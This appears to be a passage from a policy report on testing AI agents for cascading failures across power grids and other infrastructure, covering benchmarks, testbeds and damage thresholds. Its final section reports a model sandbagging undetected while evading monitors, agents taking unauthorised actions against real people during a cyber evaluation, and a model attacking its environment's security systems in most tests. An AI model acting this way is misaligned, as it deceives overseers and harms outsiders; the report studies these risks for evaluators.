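The test classes the worst 5% of pairs, 52 in total, as dangerous, but an agent may report only 20. Even a perfect agent would therefore miss 32, a false-safe rate of 62%. The rate can still be used to compare agents, but not to estimate how safe a grid is after the search.

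Calculating the rate also requires a complete list of dangerous cases. Mylonas and colleagues had one because 1,035 simulations are easy to run. No such list exists for a grid together with the railways and data centres that depend on it, so an evaluator could calculate the rate only for failures that somebody had already found or planted.

Separate scores for searching and reporting help explain a poor result. Command-R checked 13% of the worst pairs on average but got credit for only 2%, because it usually stopped without submitting a report. An evaluator who saw only the final answers would have concluded that its search had found almost nothing.

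### Information that owners keep private

The agents in the power grid test could see the whole grid, which searchers can seldom do in practice. No published evaluation appears to measure how performance changes when several owners each reveal only part of their systems.

SRE-Bench tests a smaller part of this problem. A model must work out how each of 262 compiled programs behaves. It can run and inspect the programs but can't see their source code. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

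This is encouraging for searches that use sealed models of other owners' equipment, such as grid controllers. But in SRE-Bench the AI model had the complete program. Access like this could not have revealed an owner's private settings, or anything about equipment the owner had not mentioned.

### From the test to the real system

OpenAI's browser test is a rare measurement of how well a result carries over to a better-protected target. GPT-6 Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then realised that the browser it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked the model to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. If OpenAI had stopped at the first success, it would have overstated what the model had done. In separate tests, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully protected targets.

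The browser was a favourable case because OpenAI could install the same version that the public uses, whereas there is no second copy of a national grid to test. The power grid test used a simulator that left out voltage, and Mylonas and colleagues warn that it cannot replace a full safety analysis. They plan versions with more realistic physics. Running an agent's findings through a more detailed simulator would show which ones still hold there, though both simulators could omit the same interaction.

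### Whether anyone fixes the failure

Finding a dangerous case and making it less dangerous are different skills, and the power grid test scores them separately. An agent could propose changes to how much power each generator produced, and the researchers then recalculated the damage from the 20 worst pairs. One scripted method reduced the damage by 7.7%, but none of the four language models tried to reduce it.

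OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to write reports and patches for the flaws it found in the browser and an operating system, and passed the findings to the maintainers. A repair that needs two owners to agree would be harder to test.

The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that governments should judge cybersecurity by actual harm, such as financial losses and disrupted services, rather than by internal measures such as the number of flaws discovered. It treats cybersecurity as a complex system in which policies, technologies, attackers and users interact. By this standard, finding 1,000 flaws achieves little if nobody fixes them. However, estimates of harm vary widely, and organisations collect the data inconsistently.

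Harm is even harder to use as a measure when failures are rare. If an owner fixes an interaction that would have caused a blackout once in 50 years, losses over the next decade will probably be the same as without the fix. For such failures, a completed repair confirmed by a later test is a more practical measure, although it also depends on whether the owners cooperate.

### New testbeds and the lack of common measures

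On 16 July 2026, the US Energy Department announced Stormbreaker, a more flexible way of testing AI for infrastructure, in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). The department developed Stormbreaker with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test language models and AI agents in simulated power systems and industrial control environments. It extends Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models that support grid operation and planning, which the department introduced in *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026).

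Most benchmarks give different models the same fixed set of tasks. Stormbreaker offers two other approaches:

- Configuration transfer changes one or more parts of the set-up, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measures the effect.
- Limit discovery makes a scenario harder until the model fails.

Configuration transfer could help with two of the gaps in existing tests. An evaluator could remove one owner's data from an agent's tools and measure how much worse the agent performs, or move the agent to a more realistic simulator. The department does not describe using Stormbreaker in either way. Its announcement describes the tool and gives no results.

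Limit discovery is a way to find the point at which the agent fails. A scenario could be too hard for the agent without straining the simulated grid, or easy for the agent even though the grid collapses. The method would be useful for showing how far to trust an agent's search, but it is not designed to find cascades.

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI performs offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking its progress. Stormbreaker does not by itself provide a common standard. The National Academies advise government and the public on science. Their report is a rapid consultation with experts and makes no formal recommendations.

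The consultation considers AI as a means of attack, a means of defence and a target. An accidental failure between two systems fits none of these well, but the consultation's account of the early internet is still relevant. Companies could easily demonstrate what a newly connected system could do, while security was harder to quantify and often got less attention. Evaluators may now be similarly tempted to count successful attacks, because that is easier than measuring whether several companies' systems have become safer together.

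Security Boulevard's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025) describes a broader measure, a framework proposed by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain for assessing how everyone on the internet is doing collectively. The framework sorts existing data by threat, vulnerability and consequence to look for trends. This could show whether the overall situation is improving, but a trend in past incidents gives little warning of a kind of failure that has never happened.

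### How large a disaster to test for

Some risk assessments start from a disaster and examine whether AI could help cause it. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considers a disaster costing $100 billion. It estimates that this would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

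GovAI found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make such an attack possible. The main constraint would be coordinating many skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI concludes that the scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it.

A model that let less skilled attackers do this much damage would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but the prospect of retaliation seems to deter them outside open conflict, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them. GovAI thinks attacks causing $10 billion in damage are qualitatively easier and may provide more useful thresholds. It still considers the larger scenario helpful for understanding the range of risks.

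Work on smaller scenarios has begun. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes infrastructure attacks that cause billions of dollars in direct losses. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, puts more weight on the extreme case, arguing in *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* that AI able to attack critical infrastructure without human help could threaten harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons.

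GovAI's reasons mostly concern attackers, so they don't settle what to do about accidents. An accidental cascade needs no coordination, and the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that more attacks could make accidental catastrophes more likely, and that many small attacks can add up to a catastrophe. A threshold applied to one attack at a time would miss both risks.

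Even the lower threshold of $10 billion could exclude very large accidents. GovAI's estimate works out at about $1,000 for each person who spends a week without power. At that rate, the 2025 Iberian blackout, which cut off more than 50 million people for up to 16 hours, would have cost about $5 billion. The conversion is crude because costs do not rise evenly with time, but it suggests that a blackout across two countries could fall below the threshold.

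The case for a separate test of rare, system-wide failures depends partly on how quickly they become less likely as they get larger. Suppose the yearly chance of a failure that costs more than s is proportional to

1 / sᵃ

If a is 1, failures costing between $10 billion and $100 billion add as much to the average yearly loss as those costing between $1 billion and $10 billion. If a is greater than 1, the smaller failures add more, and if it is less than 1, the larger ones do. There have been too few of the largest failures to measure a precisely for them. The Atlantic Council also treats catastrophic risk separately from routine measures of harm.

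The two positions are compatible because they serve different purposes. A developer deciding when to restrict a model needs a threshold it can test and act on, and GovAI makes a good case that $10 billion is better for this than $100 billion. A test of whether agents can find system-wide failures would help owners decide what to repair. It would not need a dollar figure, since a small failure in a simulator can reveal the same interaction as a large one.

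### The risks of running such tests

An agent that is good at finding failures between systems, or a detailed list of its findings, would also help someone who wanted to cause those failures. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that GPT-6 Astra broke into and the details of its methods, to protect systems that might remain unpatched. Withholding details works fairly well when a maintainer can release a fix within weeks. A failure between systems with different owners may remain possible for years while the owners disagree about who should act, so evaluators might have to keep the details private for much longer.

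Secrecy also protects the test, because a model may learn published answers during training. Mylonas and colleagues allow for an open version that anyone can use for development and a sealed version with hidden answers and scoring.

But outsiders cannot check a test they cannot see. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, the White House met with AI companies about a new framework for evaluating models before release, and some news outlets then reported that the US government did not plan to publish the framework. A reasonable compromise is to publish the methods and overall scores but withhold the particular failures, although even describing the methods may help an attacker somewhat.

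A poor score can also be misleading. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI has not shown that the model does this in normal use, but evaluators should consider the possibility before relying on an agent's report that it found nothing.

The tests can also harm people who aren't involved in them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, though AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm. AISI now requires staff to justify giving an agent internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. It also advises evaluators to limit in advance what an agent can reach, instead of relying on the agent to stay within its task.

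Better-behaved models would reduce this risk. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard tasks in a simulated environment would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that never failing such tests does not prove a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise the tests.

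A test that involves several owners is especially hard to make both realistic and contained. An isolated simulation has only the behaviour its builders thought to include. Connecting it to a real company's systems could reveal something new, but could also harm that company or others that never agreed to take part. The Bank of England avoided this risk in its joint exercise by asking firms what they would do, without touching their systems.
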